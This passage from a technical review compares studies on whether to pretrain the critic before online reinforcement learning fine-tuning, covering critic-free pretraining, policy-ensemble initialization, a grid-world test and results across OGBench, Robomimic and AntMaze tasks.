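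To test this, Dong and colleagues first removed two other possible causes, a weak policy and an undertrained critic. They trained a base policy to nearly 100% success and trained its critic until the values settled. They also trained ten reference critics as part of agents that learned the task almost perfectly, and averaged their values. In each state $s_i$, they then compared an action $a_i^{\text{base}}$ from the base policy with an action $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ from a reference agent. *Preference accuracy* is the share of states in which a critic prefers the reference action:

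$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i^{\text{ref}}) > Q(s_i,a_i^{\text{base}})\big].$$

The pretrained critic's preferences differed slightly from those of the reference critics. This supports the claim that their value functions differ, but does not show how much harm the difference does. A random critic does not describe a good policy either, so the mismatch alone cannot explain why the random critic performed about as well as the pretrained one.

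Actions from one pretrained policy clustered tightly, and a critic trained on that policy's data gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. Such a critic may predict accurately whether the episode will succeed, but it gives the actor almost no guidance on which action to choose. The logs were also small, with 10 to 100 demonstrations per task.

Dong and colleagues tried to fix the critic during pretraining by training it on better actions. They trained EXPO's edit policy on the log, trained a separate policy to seek high values while staying close to the base policy, and adjusted the base policy's actions toward higher values. None of the three methods improved fine-tuning or preference accuracy over ordinary critic pretraining. This result is plausible because each method uses the critic's estimates to search for better actions, and the log does not record what those actions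 would lead to.

More varied experience did help. *Initialization via Policy Ensemble* (IPE) trains several additional policies by imitation on the same data, runs them all, and adds the resulting experience to the replay buffer. The policies differ in their architectures, random starting values or subsets of the data. Across the six tasks, fine-tuning performance averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pretraining.

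With the total number of trajectories fixed, performance generally rose with the number of policies and was best with five additional ones, so the variety of policies mattered as well as the amount of data. However, the method needs extra interaction before fine-tuning, and on a real robot each additional policy needs its own trial runs. The results are averages of three runs per task.

### A new critic with a short warm-up

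*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (CFP) pretrains only the actor, by imitation, for a million updates. It then trains a critic on the log, usually for 10,000 updates, which takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Full fine-tuning follows, with the log still in the replay buffer.

The researchers applied this to four methods, including FQL and Q-chunking, on 25 OGBench tasks. The table gives average success rates across the four methods before and after a million steps of interaction.

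| Tasks (5 each) | Critic pretrained | Critic-free pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 36 → 94 | 23 → 99 |
| Three cubes | 6 → 53 | 4 → 64 |
| Four cubes | 3 → 59 | 1 → 62 |
| Button puzzle | 20 → 48 | 10 → 61 |
| Several household-style objects | 69 → 100 | 22 → 99 |

The new critic improved results with three cubes and on the button puzzle, and made little difference where both versions already succeeded. Some results got worse. On one four-cube task, Q-chunking succeeded 72% of the time with the new critic and 90% with the pretrained one. On the three Robomimic tasks, most differences were under 3 percentage points. One variant improved from 73% to 82% at fitting a nut on a square rod, while FQL dropped from 23% to 12%.

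Agents pretrained without a critic can perform worse at the start. On the last group of tasks, conventional agents began with a success rate of 69% and critic-free agents with 22%. Both ended near 100%, so the final scores don't reflect this difference, which would matter for a robot that has to work from the first day.

For three of the four methods, the comparison also changes the actor, which learns from the critic in conventional pretraining but only imitates when pretrained without one. In Q-chunking, the fourth, the policy learns by imitation either way, and the critic only selects among sampled action sequences. With this method, the new critic raised average success from 62% to 70% on three cubes and from 40% to 66% on the puzzle, with almost no change elsewhere. About two thirds of the puzzle gain comes from one task, where success rose from 1% to 85%.

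The warm-up experiments support Dong and colleagues' explanation. Letting the actor learn from the new critic during the warm-up generally helped, even though the critic started with random values. When the actor only imitated the log during the warm-up, longer warm-ups led to worse fine-tuning and lower average values. Dong and colleagues argue that the critic was then learning the value of mediocre logged behaviour. Skipping the warm-up could make training unstable.

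### The grid-world test

The true values in these robot tasks are unknown, so the researchers also built a grid environment with 16 states. One exit gives a reward of −8 and another gives 12, and three hazardous states carry a penalty. In the logged data, the agent nearly always heads for the −8 exit.

Two critics started with identical random parameters, but only one was pretrained, with 500 updates on the log. Both then received the same 500 updates on new data, most of it from a nearly optimal policy that heads for the good exit. The critic without pretraining was closer to the correct values throughout.

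Suppose the correct value of a state is 10, the pretrained critic's estimate is −7 and a new critic's estimate is 0. If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, then after ten updates the pretrained critic's error is 5.9 and the new critic's is 3.5, because the pretrained critic started further from the correct value.

The test shows that pretraining can slow a critic's learning, but its design makes this outcome likely. The logged behavior and the new policy have opposite goals, and the policy changes all at once. If the log came from a competent operator, the pretrained values could easily be closer to the correct ones than random values are. The policy is also fixed during the test, so a poor new critic cannot damage it.

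### When the pretrained critic helps

Experiments on WSRL, which fine-tunes without the logged data, support keeping the pretrained critic. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou and colleagues compared agents initialized with a pretrained critic to agents initialized with a random one. The pretrained critic sped up learning in AntMaze but gave no additional benefit in some other domains. Starting with the pretrained policy was crucial on the Kitchen tasks.

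Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from data coverage. The AntMaze logs cover most of the maze, while the Kitchen and Adroit logs are narrower, so the AntMaze critic's values should be more reliable. But they did not vary coverage within a task, and the mazes differ from the other tasks in other ways. For example, a critic whose values already reflect the distance to the goal from every corridor saves the agent from propagating a single reward back through hundreds of steps.

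More data does not always make a critic worth keeping. De Lara and Shkurti generated logs of increasing size in two environments with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the logs were large enough for earlier offline methods to learn optimal policies, fine-tuning quickly erased what the agents had learned. But all the data came from one policy, so larger logs may not have contained many more kinds of action. The critic-free study used up to 100 million transitions of largely undirected behaviour for the four-cube tasks, and the pretrained critic still gave no clear advantage on them.

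The update-to-data ratio seems less important. Dong and colleagues tested critic pretraining for both EXPO and RLPD, first with one update per step and then with 20. Pretraining made no meaningful difference at either ratio and sometimes lowered performance slightly.

How the critic is trained may matter more. Dong and colleagues' main comparison used ordinary TD learning for an imitation policy, while Zhou and colleagues mostly used Cal-QL, which improves the policy and the critic together. SMAC's critic, designed to fit SAC's later updates, transferred without a drop in performance. The negative results for ordinary pretraining therefore do not show that every pretrained critic is useless.

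Another difference between the studies is whether the new critic can still learn from the log:

| Study | Logged data during fine-tuning | Effect of pretraining the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (WSRL) | None | Faster in AntMaze, no added benefit in some other domains |
| Dong and colleagues | Half of each batch | Little or none, sometimes harmful |
| *Critic-Free Pretraining* | Whole log in the buffer | Usually no better than a short warm-up |
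| Shin and colleagues, using RLPD | Half of each batch | Almost none in AntMaze, with both networks pretrained |

In WSRL, a random critic has lost all the information in the log. In the other studies, it can relearn that information from the log during fine-tuning, and the critic-free agents start doing so before their first interaction. These studies therefore largely compare short and long training on the same log.

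Shin and colleagues' results for RLPD fit this explanation. Across six mazes, its scores totalled 579.0 without pretraining and 578.4 after a million pretraining updates to both networks. Zhou and colleagues found the pretrained critic useful in the same kind of mazes, so broad coverage alone cannot explain the benefit. However, RLPD's final scores were already close to the maximum, so pretraining could have sped up early learning without changing them much.

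None of these studies runs a direct test, which would start every agent with the same policy and compare pretrained and randomly initialized critics, with and without the log. The answer matters most when an engineer cannot keep the log, for example because it contains private medical data. A new critic must then learn everything from fresh interaction, while a pretrained one may still retain information from the log about failures and about routes the policy no longer takes.
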